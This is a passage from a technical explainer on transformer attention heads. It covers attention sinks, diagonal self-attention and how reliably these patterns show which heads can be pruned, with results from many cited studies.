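The two accounts agree that attention to the first token keeps a head's output small, and Barbero and colleagues themselves describe the result as an approximate no-op. They differ over why a small output is useful. On the surplus account, the head has nothing relevant to attend to, and the sink works around a defect of softmax. On the over-mixing account, limiting the output is useful in itself, because even relevant information does damage if too much of it spreads through too many layers.

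The evidence doesn't cleanly separate the surplus and over-mixing accounts. A larger model may have more specialised heads, each inactive on most texts, so the surplus account could explain the Llama figures too. In the most direct test of over-mixing, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a text given to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change altered the vectors at other positions far more when the prompt had no BOS token. But removing a BOS token that a model has learned to rely on can harm the model in other ways, as their training runs show.

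### Removing the BOS token

Barbero and colleagues trained models of the same size on 30 billion tokens, with and without a BOS token fixed at the front of every training sequence. They then tested each model on text with and without one. Here a head counts as having a sink if it gives the first token an average attention weight above 0.3.

| Training | Test text | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
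| No fixed BOS | begins with BOS | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| No fixed BOS | no BOS | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Fixed BOS | begins with BOS | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Fixed BOS | no BOS | 0.05% | 7.56 |

A model trained without a fixed beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token uses whichever token comes first as its attention sink. If every training sequence began with BOS, the model depends on that token. Removing it makes the sink largely disappear and raises the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which is like going from choosing among about 15 equally likely next tokens to choosing among about 1,900.

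The start of the prompt can therefore change what attention maps show. If the software leaves out a BOS token that the model expects, the first column may vanish from heads that normally have one, and the maps then show a model that is not working properly. The effect varies between pretrained models. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B without a BOS token has its massive activations at the first full stop rather than the first token. Putting the BOS token at the start moves them to that token, while inserting it after the full stop makes them appear at both the full stop and the BOS token. In Llama 2, they depend on the starting position rather than the BOS token.

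### A sign that most heads share

A bright first column is too common to distinguish inactive heads from active ones. In GPT-2 Medium, Kaul and colleagues found that the first token receives 52% of all attention and is the most attended token for 76% of pairs of a head and a reading position.

The pattern varies by layer. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters through training. They were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu gave each model 2,000 sequences of 256 mostly random tokens and sorted the heads into six classes, including attention to the first token, to the previous token and to the current one. A head was put in the class where the ratio of its attention to a uniform baseline was highest, provided that ratio was at least 30. This threshold is fairly low, because with 256 tokens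 a head can reach it by putting only about a tenth of its attention on the first token.

By the end of training, 57.8% of heads in Pythia, 80.9% in OLMo and 75.8% in OLMoE were in the first-token class. No head in the first two layers of any model was in the class at any checkpoint. OLMo's other fourteen layers have 224 heads, and 207 of them (92%) were in the class. A researcher therefore learns very little about a head in these layers from seeing a bright first column. The 17 heads without one are unusual, so they are a better place to start looking.

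Xu describes the absence of heads that attend mainly to the first token in the first two layers as a property of the architecture, not something the models learn. The evidence for this is weaker than the repeated counts of zero suggest. At the earliest checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, no layer had any such heads, so the zeros at those checkpoints don't distinguish the first two layers from the others. Xu also studied only one training run of each model. The rule doesn't hold for every model, since Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the BOS token unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

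How models build the sink offers a simpler explanation. Xu quotes Xiao and colleagues' observation that the first two layers of Llama 2 7B attend mostly to recent tokens, while later layers attend heavily to the initial tokens. The feedforward part of that model's second layer creates the massive activations, so heads can use them only from the third layer on. If the same mechanism determines where the sink starts in other models, the starting layer should vary. In Qwen3 8B, for instance, the massive activations first appear in the seventh layer.

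Sinks also take time to form. OLMo had its first three induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, after 23 billion training tokens. The share of its heads in the first-token class was 7.4% at 117 billion tokens and 70.3% at 264 billion. This order fits the surplus account, in which heads first specialise and then need somewhere to put attention when their specialty doesn't apply. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show which came first. In a partly trained model, the lack of first-column attention is therefore weak evidence that a head is active.

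Small models can also have few sinks. Kaul and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 130 million parameters in which the first token was the most attended one for only 10.5% of combinations, compared with 52.7% in a GPT-2-style model of the same size. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that shortening the key vectors from 128 numbers to 8 reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46% to 4.1%, perhaps because the sink's key is harder to separate from the others in such short vectors. Conclusions about first-column attention in toy models may therefore not apply to large ones.

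### When the bright column is somewhere else

A sink can also form outside the first column. In Llama 2 7B, the full stops and newlines that carry massive activations attract attention in the same way as the starting token. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, such delimiters attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, whatever came before them. This makes them much like the first token, which can attend only to itself, and the same feedforward amplifier then acts on them. A head that puts its unused attention on a full stop in the middle of a text produces a bright column there, which is easy to mistake for attention to something meaningful.

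Fesser and colleagues found that in three vision transformers, the attention sink moves from a special summary token in the early layers to an image patch in the deeper ones.

Sinks move the most in diffusion language models. Myrzakhan and colleagues tracked sinks from step to step in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which generate one token at a time. The sink stayed at the start throughout in Llama and Qwen, but in the diffusion models it drifted from earlier to later positions, and its position varied by orders of magnitude more. Averaging attention over all the steps would spread such a sink across many columns, and a map from a single step would show a column that may be gone a few steps later.

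### Heads that are off without a bright column

Other designs remove the need for a sink token altogether. Kaul and colleagues changed the softmax by adding 1 to its denominator:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}} .$$

The weights in a row now sum to less than one, so a head can attend to almost nothing. If ten tokens all score −5, ordinary softmax gives each of them 0.1, while this version gives each about 0.006 and the whole row sums to 0.06. The extra 1 works like an additional token with a score of zero and a value vector of zero. Even the top-left cell, which is always 1 under ordinary softmax, can now be small.

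In a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters, the change reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4% without affecting the quality of the predictions. Kaul and colleagues' headline figure, a drop from 65% to 3.3%, comes from a model with 1.4 billion parameters that they also trained with a new optimiser. They describe this figure in the abstract as the proportion of attention on the first token, but in the results as the proportion of pairs of a head and a reading position in which the first token receives the most attention.

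These models performed no worse without a first-token sink, which suggests that the sink is not the only protection against over-mixing. Their modified softmax still lets each head write very little, which limits mixing even without a sink token.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models replace the 1 with a learned number for each head, and DeepSeek-V4 uses a similar term. Qwen3-Next and its successors Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 keep the ordinary softmax and multiply each head's output by a gate $\sigma(w \cdot x_i)$, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the residual stream at the reading position. Fu and colleagues found no bright first column in the attention maps of GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next. Many heads in both models still had very low average gate values, where the gate for GPT-OSS is the attention weight that doesn't go to the learned term.

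| Design | Models | A head that is nearly off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | Llama 3, Qwen3 | has most of its weight in the first column |
| Extra term in the softmax | GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4 | has rows that sum to nearly zero |
| Gate on the output | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 | can have any attention pattern |

If a model has an extra term in the softmax, we can still tell from the attention map that a head is off by adding up each row, as long as the plotting software hasn't rescaled the rows to sum to one. The map doesn't show whether an output gate has turned a head off. A head could put a weight of 0.95 on the matching name earlier in the text, which looks like clear retrieval, while a gate of 0.01 cuts its output to a hundredth.

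It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and treat an active head as inactive. When Fesser and colleagues compared vision transformers with and without gates, the gated models had no detected no-op sinks but had more sinks that write a large shared update. At least in those models, a bright column that remains after gating is more likely to belong to a head that is writing something.

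## What does attention on the diagonal say about a head?

In a head whose attention map is bright only on the diagonal, each token attends only to itself, so the head moves no information between positions. This inference is more secure than the one from first-column attention, because it follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on the length of a value vector. But diagonal attention alone doesn't show that the head can be ignored, because the head may still write a large vector, and removing it may affect the model's output.

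### A small matrix applied to every token

When $A_{ii} = 1$, the weighted sum of value vectors has only one term:

$$h_i = W_O v_i = W_O W_V \hat x_i ,$$

where $\hat x_i$ is the token's own residual stream vector after normalisation. The queries and keys have dropped out, and the fixed matrix $W_O W_V$ works like a small feedforward layer without the nonlinear step. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 numbers per position and a value vector has 64, so the matrix can respond to at most 64 independent directions of its input.

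Real diagonal weights fall short of one, so we need to know how much the remaining weight matters. Subtracting $W_O v_i$ from the head output gives

$$h_i - W_O v_i = \sum_{j<i} A_{ij}\, W_O (v_j - v_i),$$

and since the weights in this sum add up to $1 - A_{ii}$,

$$\lVert h_i - W_O v_i \rVert \;\le\; (1 - A_{ii})\, \max_{j<i} \lVert W_O (v_j - v_i) \rVert .$$

The closer the diagonal weight is to one, the less it matters if we replace the head's attention map with the identity matrix. *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, 2025) proves a similar bound for a whole transformer block. That bound contains the same factor, one minus the token's weight on itself, plus an error term for approximating the feedforward part with a linear map.

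In this example, the third position of a three-token text again attends to all three tokens, but now with weights (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), so most of the attention stays on the token itself. The value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and $W_O$ leaves vectors unchanged, as before. The head writes (0.59, 0.77). With perfectly diagonal attention, it would write (0.6, 0.8). The difference between the two outputs has length about 0.03, well within the bound of 0.09.

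### Nothing keeps the output small

The head in this example, with a weight of 0.90 on the diagonal, writes a vector of length 0.97. When the same weight was on a first token with the value vector (0.1, 0), the output had length 0.15. The head looks equally inactive in both attention maps, but a sink usually has a shorter value vector than an ordinary token.

Training can keep a first-column head's output small by making just one value vector short, because the head uses that vector at every position. A diagonal head uses a different value vector at each position, so its output is small throughout a text only if $W_O W_V$ shrinks nearly every token's vector. This can happen, but the attention map doesn't show whether it does.

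Strongly diagonal heads occur in current language models. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) includes attention maps of two heads from Google's Gemma-3-4B, recorded on questions from the MMLU knowledge test. In the layer 31 head, tokens attend strongly to the first token, while in the layer 33 head, each token attends strictly to itself.

Measurements in *Exclusive Self Attention* (Zhai, 2026) suggest that a milder form is widespread. In a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, run on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the diagonal weights were relatively high when averaged over the heads in each layer. The weighted sum of value vectors also pointed in much the same direction as the token's own value vector, and this similarity tended to increase in later layers. The diagonal weights only partly explain the similarity, because value vectors within a sequence also tend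 to resemble one another. A head that attends to other tokens can therefore still write something close to the token's own value vector.

### Models trained without the diagonal

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a token's vector reaches the next layer whether or not any head attends to it. This route is called the skip connection, and it makes a token's attention to itself look redundant.

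Shi, Gao and colleagues (2021) came to this explanation in *SparseBERT* after a surprising result. They gave each cell of BERT's attention maps a score between 0 and 1 that could suppress attention there, and trained these scores together with the rest of the model. The diagonal cells ended up with the lowest scores, and the cells next to the diagonal with the highest.

They then retrained BERT from scratch with each token unable to attend to itself. Sequences were 128 tokens long, so this removed 128 cells from each attention map. For comparison, they trained versions with 128 randomly chosen cells removed. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and SWAG asks for the most plausible continuation of a description.

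| Version of BERT | GLUE, development set | GLUE, test set | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 83.8 | 79.7 | 82.5 |
| No diagonal | 83.9 | 80.3 | 83.5 |
| 128 random cells removed | 83.4 | 79.4 | 81.6 |

The model without a diagonal did at least as well as the original on all three. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight sparse designs, in which each token can attend to only some of the others, and found that dropping the diagonal changed the average GLUE score by −0.3 to +0.7 points. They also proved that transformers without diagonal attention can still approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function if the sequences have more than two tokens. Earlier proofs of this kind relied on the diagonal. The finding has since influenced other designs, including the sparse attention for vision models in *Fibottention* (Rahimian, Govind and colleagues, 2024).

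This is good evidence that a transformer can learn without diagonal attention, but much weaker evidence about a diagonal head in a trained model. Shi and colleagues removed the diagonal from every attention map before training, rather than removing a head. A head that would have become diagonal could therefore learn something else, and the feedforward layers could learn whatever transformation it would have applied. In a trained model, the later layers have already adapted to the diagonal head's output.

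Zhai's own proposal goes a step further than removing the diagonal. The head computes its weighted sum $y_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ as usual, and then subtracts the part that lies along the token's own value vector:

$$z_i = y_i - \frac{y_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}\, v_i .$$

Zhai trained models of three sizes, from 0.7 to 2.7 billion parameters, with and without this step. The modified models predicted text better at every size. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 0.26 points in the smallest model, 1.03 in the middle one and 1.36 in the largest. Not every benchmark improved, and the middle model lost about three points on a set of yes-or-no questions.

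The subtraction leaves the diagonal weights in place and removes the head output's whole component along $v_i$, including what other tokens contribute to it, so the gains don't show that self-attention as such was harmful. Language models can, however, learn well when no head can write along its own token's value vector.

The change also reverses the meaning of a diagonal map, so in these models a bright diagonal is a sign that a head is off. In the worked example, the subtraction takes the output from (0.59, 0.77) to (0.008, −0.006), which has length 0.01. At a diagonal weight of exactly one, the head's output is zero. Zhai notes that such a model can put unwanted attention on the diagonal, which then serves as an implicit sink.

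### Removing it from trained models

The cleanest test on a trained model comes from machine translation. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, built encoders in which seven of the eight heads in each layer had attention maps fixed in advance. One head attended to the current token, one to the previous token, one to the next token, and four to broader stretches of the sentence. Only the eighth head learned where to attend. Training still determined what the fixed heads wrote, so the current-token head was exactly the small matrix described above.

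After training, they disabled one head at a time, in all six encoder layers at once, and measured the change in BLEU, a 0-to-100 score of how closely a translation matches a reference. They did this for four language directions and two decoder sizes, giving eight results per head.

| Disabled head | Change in BLEU across the eight results |
|---|---|
| Current token | −0.15 to +0.16 |
| Previous token | −5.72 to −2.32 |
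| Next token | −2.15 to −1.12 |
| Learned head | −4.05 to +0.36 |

The full models scored roughly 23 to 31, so removing the current-token head made no practical difference, while removing the previous-token head lowered the score by up to a quarter. The models had trained with their diagonal heads but could still do without them, probably because every encoder layer also has a feedforward part that can transform each token by itself.

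Raganato and colleagues also trained a word-based version, in which all the pieces of a split word share the same attention. Disabling the current-word head had slightly larger effects in this version, where the head isn't strictly diagonal because it can carry information from one piece of a word to another.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Compressing Transformer-Based Self-Supervised Models for Speech Processing*, studied heads that had become diagonal on their own in a 12-layer speech model, which reads audio as a series of short frames. They replaced the attention maps of the most diagonal heads with identity matrices, a few at a time, and trained the rest of the model further after each round. The resulting model was only about 2 to 3% worse at recognising speech sounds than one compressed by ordinary head pruning, which removes the heads that matter least according to their gradients.

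A head with an identity map still writes $W_O W_V \hat x_i$ at every frame, so the experiment tests whether these heads need to attend to other frames, not whether the model needs the heads. The heads did need to attend to other frames a little. When Lin and colleagues replaced the attention maps with a fixed-width filter covering ten frames on each side, instead of the identity, the model did as well as with ordinary pruning.

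Lin and colleagues also give a reason for caution about treating diagonal heads as redundant. The heads that survived pruning were more diagonal on average, whereas they should have been less so if diagonal heads were redundant and pruned first. The increase came from the training between rounds of pruning, during which less diagonal heads became more diagonal, and Lin and colleagues concluded that diagonal heads have some significance. At the least, a diagonal head in a pruned and retrained model may have had a different pattern in the original.

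Menta and colleagues replaced every attention map in one layer at a time with the identity matrix, using language models from the GPT-Neo and Pythia families. In the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers, this barely lowered the model's scores on standard benchmarks, but it greatly reduced the model's ability to recite passages from its training data. In early layers, it did serious damage. So even in the late layers, the model could do without information from other tokens for some purposes but not others.

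Menta and colleagues chose the identity matrix because setting a layer's attention output to zero eventually made the model produce gibberish, though they don't report measurements of this. If it holds up, the model can need a late attention layer for what it does to each token separately, even where the layer's ability to combine tokens hardly matters.

### A diagonal head that the model needs

A 2023 circuit analysis found a single head of this kind in a small language model. The model has four layers of attention and no feedforward parts, and it learned from ordinary text and Python code. Python functions often begin with a docstring, a description that lists the function's arguments in order:

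```
def fetch(self, load, size, files, last):
    """fetch a record

    :param load: first block
    :param size: block length
    :param
```

The next word should be "files". The model gets this kind of prompt right about 75% of the time. It could do so in several ways, for instance by counting lines or by ruling out names that the docstring has already used. To isolate one method, the researchers added extra argument names to the definition, so that these shortcuts no longer gave the right answer. The model then had to find "size" in the definition and copy the name after it, "files". It was still right 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the names. Its average logit difference, the score of the right name minus that of the best wrong one, was 0.5.

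To find the heads responsible, the researchers also ran the model on prompts with some of the argument names replaced by random words. They then copied the output of one head at one position from that run into the normal run, a technique called activation patching. Head 0.5, in the first layer (the numbering starts at zero), was among the heads that stood out. Patching it changed the logit difference by up to 1.1, more than twice the model's average. The head mattered at "size" and "files" in the definition and at "size" in the docstring.

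The logit difference depends little on head 0.5 carrying information between these words. The researchers replaced the head's attention map with the identity matrix for the whole prompt, so that every token could attend only to itself, and this removed less than 0.1 of the logit difference. About three quarters of that loss came from the head's map at one position, "size" in the docstring, through its effect on where a head in the next layer attends.

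Head 0.5 matters because it transforms each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model, and later heads use the result. The head is inactive in the sense that it moves almost no information needed for the task from one token to another, but the model still depends on its output. A researcher who discarded every head that could be replaced with a diagonal one would lose an essential part of this circuit.

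The skip connection doesn't make such a head redundant, because it carries the embedding forward unchanged and the later heads have learned to use the version that head 0.5 produces. The docstring model has no feedforward layers, so it has fewer ways to transform a token than BERT or a translation encoder. A diagonal head may therefore matter less in a full-sized model. But the docstring result shows that a head isn't always dispensable just because it doesn't combine information from different tokens.

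Patching replaces head 0.5's output with the vector the head would have written for a different word, so the residual stream then holds the right word from the embedding and the wrong one from the head. Some of the change of 1.1 may come from this conflict, and deleting the head's output instead could do more or less damage.

The identity test, which replaces a head's map and measures what changes, can also reveal that a head behaves like a diagonal head even when its map has bright cells away from the diagonal. In the first layer, two copies of the same word have the same embedding apart from position information, so a head at the second "size" that attends to the first gets nearly the same value vector as it would from attending to itself.

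### On the diagonal or next to it

These arguments all apply to weight exactly on the diagonal. In a small picture, a previous-token head could be mistaken for a diagonal one, and the translation results show how serious that mistake could be. Disabling the current-token head changed almost nothing, while disabling the previous-token head lowered the BLEU score by more than two points in every test.

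Numbers avoid the problem if we compute them separately. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) defines one score for a head's average attention from each token to itself and another for its average attention to the previous token. In the notation used here, for a text of $T$ tokens, these are

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{ii} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} A_{i,i-1} .$$

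The docstring circuit depends on "fuzzy previous-token heads", which attend mostly to the previous token but also to the few before it, and sometimes to the current one. One of them, head 2.0, carries information about "size" to the position of "files", which lets the model predict that "files" comes next. From a distance, this head's attention map would look like a thick diagonal.

Descriptions in the literature often don't separate a token's attention to itself from its attention to nearby tokens. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports diagonal patterns in the final layer of Llama-2-7B-chat and describes them as a focus on "local information". That phrase fits attention to nearby tokens at least as well as it fits attention to the token itself, and the map is an average over all the heads in the layer.

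In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied how much models rely on attention maps that vary with the text. They averaged each head's map over many texts and found a "diagonal pattern" in about 90% of the resulting matrices. Their definition of this pattern includes heads in which tokens attend mostly to neighbouring words as well as heads in which tokens attend mostly to themselves, so the result does not show that nine heads in ten barely move information between tokens.

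Their experiments show that the difference matters. They froze RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, replaced all its attention maps with fixed matrices, and trained a small classifier on the results. These are the scores on three of their tasks (higher is better).

| Maps in every head | Judging grammaticality | Judging sentiment | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Each head's average map | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
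| Identity matrix | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| All zeros | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Replacing the average maps with the identity matrix lowered the score for finding names from 0.89 to 0.55. It should have made little difference if most of the maps had been truly diagonal. Some of the loss comes from heads with other patterns, since about 40% of the average maps put most of their weight on special tokens, sometimes in combination with the diagonal. But attention to neighbours must account for a good part of it, because a matrix with the most weight on the current token and gradually less on more distant ones scored 0.77. The identity matrix did no better than zeros, so what the heads did to each token separately didn't help the classifier once all exchange between tokens was gone.

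A numerical score can also fail to separate heads that attend to their own position from heads that attend to nearby ones. Lin and colleagues measure how diagonal a head is by the average distance between the reading frame and the frames it attends to, scaled so that a perfect diagonal scores 1. Their speech model averaged 0.64, which they call high, but a head that spreads its attention evenly over a long recording scores about 0.56. A head that attends only to the previous frame scores about 0.997 on a recording of 500 frames, although every vector it writes comes from another position.

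## How many heads that look inactive can be removed?

Researchers can test how many heads that look inactive are removable by removing them and checking whether the model still gets its answers right. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) traces this line of work to two 2019 papers, by Michel and colleagues and by Voita and colleagues, which found that models could lose many of their heads with little harm to accuracy.

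Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested whether a bright first column is a good way to choose which heads to remove. They tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When they chose heads by attention weight on the first token, they could remove 4.6% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's. With the best of their other scores, they could remove 12.2%.

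### Six ways to score a head

A head's weighted sum of value vectors at position $i$, before the output matrix, is $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. The study uses six scores.

| Score | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| First-token weight | average of $A_{i1}$ over all positions $i$ |
| Attention entropy | average of $-\sum_j A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$ over all positions $i$ |
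| Average value norm | average length of the value vectors $v_j$ |
| First value norm | length of $v_1$ |
| Average output norm | average length of $o_i$ over all positions $i$ |
| Last output norm | length of $o_T$ |

Only the first two can be read off an attention map. Entropy is high when a head spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on a few tokens. A perfect first column and a perfect diagonal both have an entropy of zero, so you can't tell them apart by entropy.

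Each score also has a version normalised by layer, which makes twelve in all. This version divides a head's score by the average score in its layer. Suppose the four heads of a layer have average output norms of 0.3, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. The layer's average is 1.0, so the first head scores 0.3, and a threshold of 0.4 would mark it as inactive. The division makes the same threshold usable in layers and models whose vectors differ in length. But if every head in a layer has a small output, the normalised score can't mark them all as inactive.

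Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recomputed the scores for each question, set the outputs of all heads past the threshold to zero, and let the model answer. They restored all heads before the next question, so the removed heads could differ between questions. They tried seven thresholds for each score, removing at most 30% of heads, and also removed heads at random for comparison.

### What they found

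These are the largest shares of heads they could zero while staying within 1% of the original accuracy, averaged here by model family.

| Models | First-token weight | Best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (4 models) | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-2 (4 models) | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (6 models) | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| All 14 | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The average output norm, normalised by layer, was the best score in eight models and among the top three in 13. First-token weight was the best in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues write that their own scores are always less than 0.3 points behind first-token weight, but in Qwen2.5-14B the gap is 1.2 points (11.0% against 9.9%).

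OLMo-2 accounts for much of the overall difference. Without the four OLMo-2 models, the averages are 5.9% for first-token weight and 10.3% for the output norm. In OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a version fine-tuned on example answers, first-token weight found 1.7% of heads and the output norm found 19.0%. The sink's location is probably one reason. An earlier version of the study, *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), includes attention maps in which OLMo-2 7B splits its unused attention between the first token and a later sink, while the sink in Qwen2.5-7B is the second token. A score that measures only first-column attention will miss heads like these, even if attention to a sink is a good sign of inactivity.

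The position of the sink can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama-3.1-8B uses the first token as its main sink, but using first-token weight still identified only 8.6% of its heads, compared with 17.1% using the output norm.

First-token weight was also hard to calibrate. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed very different thresholds for it on three datasets, while the thresholds for the layer-normalised output norm were nearly the same.

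| Dataset | First-token weight | Output norm |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.077 | 0.457 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.265 | 0.435 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.109 | 0.473 |

On MMLU, a head in this model could rank among the top 15% by giving the first token 8% of its attention, which is too little to appear as a bright column. Some of the variation may come from prompt length, since the fixed cell $A_{11} = 1$ counts for more in a short prompt. The selected heads also differed between datasets. On MMLU they were mostly in later layers, including over 60% of the heads in layer 23, while on PIQA they included over half of the heads in layer 3.

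### Was the comparison fair?

The main comparison sets first-token weight against whichever of eleven other scores did best in each model. This biases the comparison against first-token weight, because choosing the best score after seeing the results makes that score look better than it is.

The published figures for the layer-normalised output norm alone are enough to show that this doesn't overturn the result. That measure did best in eight of the 14 models, with shares between 7.5% and 20.6%. Even if it had identified no removable heads in the other six, its average over all 14 would be 8.3%, well above 4.6%.

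The 2025 version also compared the two scores directly, in six models without fine-tuning and on four multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, 18.7% of heads could be removed using the output norm while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, compared with 11.3% using first-token weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two were nearly tied at 19.6% and 19.1%, although in the revised study the output norm identified twice as many heads in that model as first-token weight did. The output norm therefore seems to be the better guide, but how much better depends a good deal on the benchmark and the thresholds.

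The same caution applies to the counts. The 14 models are eight pretrained models and six fine-tuned versions of them. For OLMo-2, the best score identified 8.3% of heads as removable in the pretrained model and 19% to 21% in the three fine-tuned ones, although fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of scores. The increase probably has more to do with how well the model tolerates losing heads, or with the coarse grid of seven thresholds, than with changes in the scores.

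Another possible weakness is that the output norm uses $o_i$, the vector before the output matrix, so a head with a very large $W_O$ could write a large vector and still score low. The researchers repeated the test on three models with the norm taken after the matrix, and the share of removable heads was between 8% and 9% with either norm. That is reassuring, although even a short vector can matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction.

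MMLU is undemanding in one respect, because the model only has to prefer the right letter out of four. The 2025 version included one task with written answers, the school maths problems of GSM8K. The output norm did well there too, identifying 16% to 27% of heads in three models that could be removed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. First-token weight identified 16.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and none in the other two. The revised paper leaves generated text to future work and warns that wrongly zeroing a single head can ruin everything the model writes afterwards.

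Zeroing a head's output deletes any constant vector that the head adds to every text, whereas replacing the output with its average would preserve that vector. In Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers also tried replacing outputs with random noise of the same mean and spread. They could do this to more than 11% of heads and keep accuracy within 0.5% of the original, though zeroing did less damage.

None of the twelve scores measures attention on the diagonal. First-token weight will almost never flag a diagonal head, and the output norm will flag one only if the head's output is small. Some of the heads that the study zeroed may well have been diagonal, but its results don't show how many, or whether diagonal attention would have been a useful sign of inactivity.

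A head that goes unused on one question could be needed for the next, so 12.2% is not how much these models could be shrunk. Using the output norm to identify inactive heads also saves no computation, because the model has to compute a head's output before its norm can be measured.

### Removing sink heads for good

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* tests which heads a model can lose permanently. The researchers computed each head's average weight on the BOS token while the model answered MMLU questions, then ranked the heads by this score. They zeroed the top-ranked heads' parts of the output matrix, so those heads contribute nothing on any text. They left the first and last layers alone and did nothing afterwards to help the model adjust.

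The table shows the results of removing 12.5% of heads in three models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. It is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Average of eight multiple-choice tests | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
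| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 59.7 → 59.4 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 65.3 → 63.4 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 7.7 → 11.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 70.1 → 69.0 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 17.3 → 19.9 |

The multiple-choice averages barely changed. With 25% of heads removed, they fell further, to 62.4 in Gemma-3-4B, 63.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 60.2 in Qwen3-4B, while the larger Gemma-3-12B fell from 71.6 to 69.4.

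On MMLU, this fits the inactive-heads study reasonably well. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove 8.6% of its heads, chosen by first-token weight, before its score fell by 1%. Here, removing 12.5% of its heads lowered its score by 1.9 points.

Removing the heads lowered Qwen3-4B's average on the eight multiple-choice tests by less than one point but cut its score on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, by almost two thirds, so the multiple-choice results alone are misleading. One likely reason is that the researchers chose the heads only once, based on their behaviour on MMLU. A head that attends to the BOS token throughout a history question may still contribute to a calculation, and it can't do so once it is permanently removed. Mistakes also matter more in long answers, since an early one carries through to the end.

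The two studies disagree more about which sign is best. *Garbage Attention* compares the BOS score with two established pruning criteria, Mag-SP and Wanda-SP. Mag-SP ranks heads by the size of their weights. Wanda-SP multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the activations that feed into them, so it is related to the output norm. Removing heads by BOS score preserved the multiple-choice average better than either criterion in every model, whereas Sandoval-Segura and colleagues usually found the size of the output to be the better guide. But Wanda-SP is not the same as a layer-normalised output norm, which *Garbage Attention* didn't test. Wanda-SP's rank also depends on how performance is measured. In Llama-3.1-8B with a quarter of the heads removed, it left the perplexity at 10.8, compared with 20.6 for the BOS score (lower is better).

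A model can lose only so much attention, whatever ranking is used to choose what to remove. When the researchers removed all attention from 23 of the 34 layers in Gemma-3-4B, its perplexity rose to about 2.5 million and its multiple-choice average fell to 33.1, close to guessing.

*Garbage Attention* also hypothesizes that diagonal heads may be redundant, on the grounds that a head in which each token attends only to itself acts as an identity map and adds no new context. The researchers didn't remove any heads for being diagonal. Such a head adds no new context, but it isn't an identity map, because it still applies $W_O W_V$ to each token's vector.

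*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) removes the query and key matrices from the upper layers, so the model can skip the attention computation there, and rescales the attention part's contribution to compensate. If the value and output matrices stay in place, each pruned head does exactly what a perfectly diagonal head does.

### Heads with the same score and opposite effects

*Garbage Attention* also reports removing heads one at a time. Removing heads with high BOS scores hardly affected MMLU accuracy in any of three models, while removing heads with low scores had more varied effects.

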